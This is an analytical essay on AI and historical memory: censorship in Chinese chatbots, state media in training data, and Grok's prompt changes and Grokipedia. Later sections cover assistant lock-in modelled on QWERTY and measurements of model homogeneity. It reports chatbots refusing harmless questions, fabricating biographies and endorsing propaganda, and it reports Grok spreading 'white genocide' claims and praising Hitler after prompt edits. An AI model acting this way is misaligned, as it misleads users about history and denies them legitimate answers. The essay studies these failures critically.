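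Chatbots complicate the censors' work because nobody can review an answer before a user asks for it. When China Media Project (2024) tried to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings with a Chinese chatbot called Spark, it got mixed responses, as long as the questions were not too direct. A year later, DeepSeek refused to discuss the killings, according to Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025). It also refused to discuss the Cultural Revolution, while Baidu's ERNIE Bot gave the Communist Party's version of it. Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, does not acknowledge the Tiananmen killings either, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports. Users have downloaded Qwen more than three billion times, and American firms including Airbnb and Uber use it.

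### What Chinese rules require of a chatbot

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any AI service offered to the public in mainland China. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, among other things. A company that discovers banned content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by training it further), and report the content to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies.

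The Chinese national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets out how to test a model. A company compiles at least 10,000 banned keywords and updates them at least once a week. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each list, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

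The second list has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoided all Chinese history would fail. The easiest way to pass both tests is probably to train the model to give approved answers. The standard also directs companies to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". This makes consensus-anchored AI an official goal in a country where the state strongly influences what the public hears.

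ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the standard is recommended rather than legally binding. But it largely repeats a 2024 document that, according to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, sets the criteria for the compulsory security assessment. A company that ignored the standard would probably struggle to get approval.

### 145 questions for nine models

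Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five from OpenAI or Meta. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. In the "completely inaccurate" column, the range for non-Chinese models covers only OpenAI's.

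| Model | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | – |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Non-Chinese models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% | 6–10% |

Some errors were fabrications. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Refusals also extended to harmless subjects. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry inscriptions praising Mao.

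Censorship of the Chinese text that models learned from seems unlikely to be the main reason Chinese models refused more often. If it were, the language of the question should matter a great deal, but the difference in refusals between Chinese and English questions, though real, was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and the rest. Lower quality or different user tastes also seem unlikely to explain that gap, because they should affect answers to mild political questions too, and the gap was far smaller on the 30 mildest. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, which may point to regulation. Its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the censorship.

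Their accuracy test is lenient, since an answer that mentions a journalist's arrest and then justifies it would presumably pass. Newer studies also measure slant. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov put hundreds of sensitive questions to current models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026). DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions, as one would expect from companies trying to pass both halves of the official test. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics and found balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

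The censorship is partial. One current Chinese model in Ozerov's test answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations. Chinese models also leaned less towards Beijing in English than in Chinese, and telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced the lean further.

### Answers that vanish from the screen

Training text, post-training, system prompts and retrieval all shape a chatbot's answers, and companies also censor outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions, in English and two kinds of Chinese script, to five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025. They decrypted the traffic between the service and the user's computer and found filters on the questions, the search results and the answers. The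 filters on questions were very consistent, but those on answers were less so and often acted so late that a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it.

Users sometimes see an answer disappear. On 17 November 2026, researchers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. It found 29 results, opened five pages, including reports of accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism", and began to summarise them. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports that on two occasions during its tests of nine models, text appeared on the screen and then disappeared.

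### State media in other countries' models

A government can also influence models it does not regulate, because their developers train on text from the open web. State media tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with these articles. That is only 1.64% of the Chinese text, but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, reaching 24% for some keywords.

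To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered no and described China as a democratic country. Other state-controlled news on the same events had a weaker effect, so the scripting itself seems to matter. However, Llama 2 is a small, old model trained on little Chinese text, so it would have been unusually easy to influence.

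Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had learned from the same material. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without labels showing which was which. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models were also more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free.

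This last result is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may view its government more favorably even without state influence. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could be explained in other ways, and base their conclusion on all six together. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main studies on current models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

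Fortune (2026) points out that none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. It does give governments a reason to try.

Developers can filter out such material, but somebody has to decide what counts as propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of TildeOpen, a model built for European languages, used a Latvian media regulator's list of restricted Russian sites and also filtered Russian text by topic. They argue that Russian pages on gay rights reflect a law against dissent more than what Russians think. A list of sites alone would not have worked on the Chinese material, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and most were copies on other sites.

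### Grok's instructions

Grok, the xAI assistant that El Salvador is bringing into its schools, also answers questions on Elon Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025, when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. It pushed this false claim in unrelated conversations for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

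xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI promised extra checks but did not disclose what had happened to the staff responsible. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll that May, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit behind the "white genocide" responses was to blame.

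In July xAI itself added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction on 8 July. Four days later the company apologised, but it mainly blamed an update to the code around the model rather than the instruction. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

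By each of these explanations, one person or a few lines of text could change what Grok told everyone about the past. In July, the company may not have foreseen the result. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". An owner who wants to entrench one version of history may therefore find the system prompt an imprecise tool.

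### Grokipedia

An encyclopedia gives its owner more control over detail. On 27 October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered politically biased. Grok writes and revises the articles, of which there were 885,279 at launch. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles in its sample came largely from Wikipedia under its free licence, and these were on average 90% similar to the originals. Later versions of Grokipedia seem to rely less on Wikipedia's text, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025).

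The articles Grokipedia rewrote differ more from Wikipedia's. They were 3.2 times as likely as the Wikipedia versions to cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one the editors have blacklisted. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

One weakness of the comparison is that Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias, drew up the list of bad sources. Another is that Grokipedia articles cite about twice as many sources, which would roughly double the chance of including a bad one even if Grokipedia chose them just as carefully. That could explain a ratio of 2, but not 3.2 or 13, and Grokipedia also had a lower share of reliable sources overall. However, it relied more than Wikipedia on academic and government sources, and less on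 news sites.

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest corrections for review. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) looked at edits made soon after this feature appeared, and found that the kinds of contributors who worked on the same page at the two sites were only weakly similar. So Grokipedia may attract people whom Wikipedia does not, but Grok, which xAI controls, makes the revisions.

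### A US rule on ideological neutrality

Governments outside China have also begun to set terms for what AI says. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which lets federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful, which includes putting historical accuracy first, and ideologically neutral. As an example of the problem, the order cites a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

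The order is much narrower than China's rules because it covers only what the government buys. But it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of dogma, so the government is taking a side on what neutrality means. A company might also give all users the government's version of its model to avoid maintaining two. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts to the agency, but this doesn't inform the public.

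### Changes without a record

Libraries keep old textbooks, and Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article. But an AI company can change its model's answer without leaving a public record of the old one. The change can be unintentional, since any update may affect answers on subjects the company never considered.

| What changes | Who can change it | What outsiders can still check |
|---|---|---|
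| Model weights | The developer | Old versions, if people downloaded them |
| System prompt | The developer or operator | Past prompts, if the company publishes them |
| Retrieval | The developer, search engine or publishers | Archived copies of web pages, but not the answers based on them |
| Filter outside the model | The company running the service | Usually nothing |

A new model can differ sharply from the last. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when tested in Chinese, DeepSeek's older chat model passed five of ten questions about Taiwan's status and its later R1 model passed none. The test is small, but a user who had relied on the older model would have had no notice of the change.

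Silent revision is also hard to detect because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Suppose an assistant mentions civilian deaths in 90% of its answers about a massacre, and in 70% after an update. Someone who asks once before the update and once after has a 27% chance (0.9 × 0.3) of getting a first answer that mentions the deaths and a second that omits them. Without an update, the chance would still be 9% (0.9 × 0.1). Asking 100 times on each date would usually reveal the change, since the expected drop of 20 percentage points is nearly four times its standard error.

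Few people keep records on that scale. Pan and Xu have put their data in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, and published all 145 questions, so anyone can ask them again. WildChat, the dataset behind the lock-in hypothesis, preserves a year of dated conversations with older OpenAI models. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. Published prompts don't show everything that shapes a chatbot's answers, though. If xAI's account of the July incident is right, the main fault was in other code.

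The best record of a model is a working copy of it. Ozerov could still test DeepSeek R1 in October 2026, 21 months after its release, because DeepSeek had made the model's files public. When a company withdraws a model whose files it never published, nobody outside the company can test it again. Future historians may therefore be able to examine China's censored models more closely than most American ones.

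### How much people can undo

Anyone with a model's files can also retrain it. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that on 31 October 2026 the company Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed. As of the next day, the paper had found no independent replication of the company's measurements. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing but could still show the original lean. Running a model on one's own computer also avoids any filters that the developer applies only on its website. Many businesses will not go to this trouble. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese models have proved competitive on the world market despite the censorship.

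Outside China, anyone can check an answer about 1989 against photographs, books and survivors' testimony, so any lock-in there is soft. In mainland China the government blocks ChatGPT and many foreign sites, so checking takes skill and carries some risk. People also need a reason to check. Pan and Xu point out that users who already know about a sensitive subject lose little when a model refuses to answer, while those looking for basic facts lose the most. Those users can at least infer from a refusal that something is missing, which they can't do from a fluent account of the official version. The move from refusing to endorsing that version may therefore make censorship harder to notice, even as the models answer more questions.

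Users noticed Grok's worst changes within hours or days because the answers were bizarre, and xAI reversed them. An edit that only made an assistant mention a massacre half as often might last for months. Nobody can tell how common such edits are, because the known cases are the ones people caught.

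## The QWERTY keyboard: how an early default can outlast its reasons

In 2025, anyone who disliked Grok's answers about history could switch to a different assistant within a minute. A bad answer does more lasting damage if people stay with the product that gives it. The QWERTY keyboard is economists' standard example of people staying with a product after the reasons for it have gone, though they have argued since the 1980s about whether it is a good example.

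### David's account and the reply

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he spent about six years rearranging the keyboard and arrived at something close to QWERTY. The arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, according to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Inventors were already building typewriters that avoided this jamming. Some of these had a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

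Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and from the start its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. David called this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depended on the order of early events and a small early lead could decide it. August Dvorak patented a different layout in the 1930s. After experiments in the 1940s, the US Navy reported that the layout's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

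Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Their later *Reason* article, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they searched several libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy held by Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, who became 75% faster, and given 18 others more practice on QWERTY, who became 28% faster. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout and, by one expert's account, ran the experiment himself.

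The US government commissioned another test in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. They then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists given the same extra practice. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the government kept QWERTY in 1956.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert, who helped with David's research, accepts that switching from QWERTY would probably not have been worthwhile. But in *Path Dependence* he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing instruction, and he cites an estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the difference at 2% to 6%. So QWERTY's early lead may well have mattered, but the harm was much smaller than David's readers came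 to believe.

Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that scholars had copied citations of the Navy study from one another without reading it. An AI that followed the consensus in 1989 would probably have repeated the ten-day figure too.

### Which errors could people have fixed?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees.

| Degree | What happened | Could people have done better? |
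|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice stuck, and it was as good as any other | No |
| Second | An early choice stuck, and later turned out to be worse | Not with what they knew, or not at a cost worth paying |
| Third | An early choice stuck although a better option was known and worth its cost | Yes |

Only third-degree path dependence is an error that someone could have fixed. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because anyone who knows of a better option can usually make money by promoting it. If retraining typists always costs more than it saves, QWERTY is at worst a second-degree case. Laboratory evidence also supports their view. Hossain and Morgan looked in 2009 for groups that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

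Puffert's strongest example on the other side is the small coal wagon that British railways used until after the Second World War. One historian estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, regulations protected the owners, and the savings would come only once most of the old wagons were gone. Even this case may not be third-degree, because nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the regulations.

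The test is harder to apply to beliefs. In 1955 no one knew that bacteria caused most stomach ulcers, so by this scheme the acid theory was a second-degree case, regrettable but reasonable at the time. But the scheme takes people's ignorance as given. If an assistant talks every researcher out of running the decisive study, the error still counts as reasonable, even though the assistant helped cause the ignorance behind it.

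### Arthur's model with two assistants

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how small chance events can decide which of two products takes a market. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one product permanently. The crucial assumption is increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

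Suppose the products are two AI assistants, A and B, and half of all users prefer each. A user gains 10 from the preferred assistant and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the one chosen. Early arrivals follow their own tastes. When A has 50 users and B has 35, someone who prefers B would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 from B, and so picks B. When A has 60 and B still has 35, the same person would get 14 from A and 13.5 from B, and so picks A. In general, people who prefer B choose A once

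8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, or a − b > 20,

where a and b are the numbers of earlier users. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead grows with each arrival.

Until that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running tally of coin tosses. If people who are exactly indifferent follow their own taste, one assistant locks in after an average of 441 arrivals (21²) from a level start, and each is equally likely to win. An assistant that happens to get ten users ahead wins 74% of the time.

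Even a weak default can have a large effect here. If a phone maker preinstalls A and this sways two in every hundred new users, so that 52% lean towards A, A's chance of taking the whole market rises from 50% to 84%. If the default sways five in a hundred, the chance is 98.5%.

Undoing the result gets more expensive over time. When A leads by 25, a payment of just over 0.5 per person would bring those who prefer B back to it. When A leads by 1,000, it has to exceed 98. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a product that has lost, while large ones may simply drive out the winner. He also found that both products can survive if the benefit of extra users levels off.

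The model leaves out owners who promote their products. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone gains 10 from product A plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A, and 4 from product B plus 0.3 for each earlier user of B. Each newcomer picks A, although with more than 30 users B would be better for everyone. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could pay people to start. Payments totalling 63 to the first 20 users would make B as attractive as A, and after that B would need no subsidy. AI companies do something similar when they give their assistants away. But how much a company can pay depends on its funds, and a rich company can buy an early lead for a worse product.

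### What could tie people to an assistant

Five features of the AI market might produce lock-in, but they do not all work in the way Arthur described.

| Feature | Does each user add value for the next? | What it could fix in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stored user history | No | The company |
| Developer tools | Yes, if they work with only one assistant | The company |
| Distribution deals | Indirectly, through revenue | The company |
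| User data | Yes, though the benefit may level off | The company, and its current users' views |
| Training on older models' outputs | Yes, for an answer, whichever company gives it | The values |

An assistant's memory of a user's projects and preferences makes it harder for that user to leave, but doesn't make the assistant more attractive to anyone else. This switching cost may be falling. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can do the work of moving from one service to another, so the lasting obstacles to switching will be histories that users cannot export and other people who refuse to move.

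Developer tools are the closest parallel to the keyboard. When more people use an assistant, more programmers build tools for it, and those tools attract more users. However, since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all supported a common standard for connecting tools to models, which makes it easier to use one tool with several assistants.

Distribution and user data probably matter more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists both among the assets that protect large AI companies, along with bundled products and the capacity to serve many customers. Taboga considers the advantage from user data uncertain because rivals may be able to copy much of it through distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

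Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could weaken a company's lead while spreading its model's values. If a new company trains its model on ChatGPT's answers, users can leave OpenAI and still get something like OpenAI's judgment about what is offensive or which questions are settled. Ordinary web text can have the same effect, since every developer trains on pages that people wrote with older assistants. In Arthur's terms, the answers are then the products competing for adopters, and one answer can become dominant even if no company does.

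### How easily people switch

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that many people use several assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. But 58% relied mainly on ChatGPT and 25% on Gemini, a much wider gap than in past-month use (86% and 77%, respectively).

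People can also use several assistants without getting several opinions on the same subject. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. Someone who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about history still gets only one assistant's account of history.

Reputation may be another source of increasing returns, because a famous product can win the trust of people who have never used it. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The figure was 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude, although 76% of Claude's users ranked it that highly.

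In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found even more mixing in late 2025, when 82% of their respondents used two or more assistants. They recruited mainly through technology forums, and about 80% of respondents used AI daily, so the result is weak evidence about casual users. Most people who had switched came from ChatGPT, which is unsurprising because it had the most users. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who came to it from a rival. The researchers attribute this to habit, but people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left.

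ChatGPT, the early leader, lost share of American prompts during the first half of 2026, which is stronger evidence against lock-in to one company. In Arthur's model, a leader that has passed the threshold wins every new user, so it could not lose share this way. But Gemini gained much of its audience through Google's existing products, which only a few companies could copy, so a new company without an operating system or a search engine may still find it hard to enter the market.

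Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, give newcomers another way to enter the market. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked third on a composite index of model ability, Taboga reports. Over the next two days, shares in the rival Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Investors may have expected the American companies to keep their customers, although other news also moved prices that week. Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand, so a capable model is not enough to win users away from a default.

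### What competition remedies can reach

In 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. The following year the judge barred exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google is still allowed to pay for default placement. If defaults work even roughly as they do in Arthur's model, a non-exclusive default could still have a large effect early in a market.

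The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to make defaults easy to change, offer a choice of search engines and browsers, and let users take their data elsewhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also lets people obtain and reuse much of the personal data they give companies. For AI, such rules would help most if users could move years of conversations to a new assistant in a form it could use.

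These remedies make it easier to switch from one company to another. They would do little about values that rival assistants share, because a user who switches would find the same values in the new assistant. A regulator could therefore create a competitive market without reducing the lock-in of beliefs.

### Where the keyboard comparison fails

Typists needed to share a layout because they worked on other people's machines, but someone who asks an AI about a war or a vaccine gains little from using the same assistant as a colleague. Users in Arthur's model also choose only once, whereas a person can choose a new assistant for every question. Both differences make lock-in to an AI company less likely than lock-in to a keyboard layout. But computers have let people change their layout for little or no money for decades, and few have done so. Habit may be the reason, or the gain may be too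 small to bother with.

The biggest difference between QWERTY and an AI model is that the keyboard layout stays fixed, while a developer can change the model's values overnight. If hundreds of millions of people stay with one assistant out of habit, their beliefs may all shift when its owner edits the system prompt, rather than freeze.

Users who prefer an older AI model's answers often cannot keep using it. A typist could keep an old typewriter, but when a company withdraws a closed model, its users have to accept the replacement or leave the service.

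## Whether many competing models give many viewpoints

Switching assistants exposes people to few new viewpoints unless there is model pluralism, meaning that the available AI systems differ in their views and values, not just their makers. Researchers have tried to measure this pluralism by comparing what different models write and which mistakes they share.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 questions that have many good answers, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. They took the questions from WildChat, the archive of conversations also used to study the lock-in hypothesis, and called the collection Infinity-Chat. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of the questions, asking each model every question 50 times.

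A program measured similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both models used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

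Answers to different questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same question will share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave clearly different ideas in response to the same question. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do converge, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

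The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers of 25 models formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found that the weaver was rare, which makes the models look more uniform on this question than first reported. In a pool of answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. Among 15 newer models, 81% of answers used the river.

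But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded the responses because they suspected AI had written most of them.

### Compared with people and with web search

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared human and model answers on three tasks: thinking of uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They measured the share of human answers that had a similar model answer. A second, equally large set of human answers contained similar answers to about 89% of the first set. Five open models averaged between 50% and 55%, even at the more random of two settings, and fell furthest behind on unusual answers. Each model added to a pool raised the share by less than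 the one before, and the whole pool still covered less than the second set of human answers did. The models are small or medium-sized and several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

On factual subjects, models seem to be getting more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and historical events in 12 countries. They worded the request for each topic in 200 ways, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure of diversity is

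exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims with meaning i. A model that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, and one that mostly repeats a few of them scores much less.

Newer versions were more diverse than older ones in three of the four model families. GPT-5 scored highest, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% more. Models were more diverse when they could look up documents, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so errors may account for part of the web's lead. Hardly anyone asks about a topic in 200 ways or reads 40 web pages about it, so the gap for a typical user could be larger or smaller.

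### The same wrong answers

Shared mistakes are a better sign of dependence than shared answers, since even independent models will agree when they are all correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. On the second, where questions usually had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

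Some of this agreement would arise even among unrelated models, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Students who had never met would also share more errors than random guessers for this reason. And if the answer key is wrong, good models that give the correct answer will be marked as sharing an error, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

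More recent tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

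### Ten models that count as 1.6

A standard formula converts correlated errors into an effective number of independent sources. Suppose n models each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were independent, an average of m models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

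m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten models with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent sources. Adding more models soon adds little, because the number of effective independent sources can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
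| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Someone who treats their agreement as three separate confirmations double-counts evidence, much like the people in the lock-in model.

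*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure probably overstates the models' dependence, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that the user takes a simple average. It doesn't account for errors that all the models make on every question, such as always guessing 10% too high, which averaging cannot reduce. It also doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet on the same test, a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was slightly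 more accurate (93.3%) than one of the combined group (91.5%).

Pairwise correlations also cannot show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. All three might be right on a quarter of questions, with exactly two wrong on each of the rest. Or all three might be wrong on a quarter of questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. The formula gives three independent sources in both cases, even though the models never all fail at once in the first.

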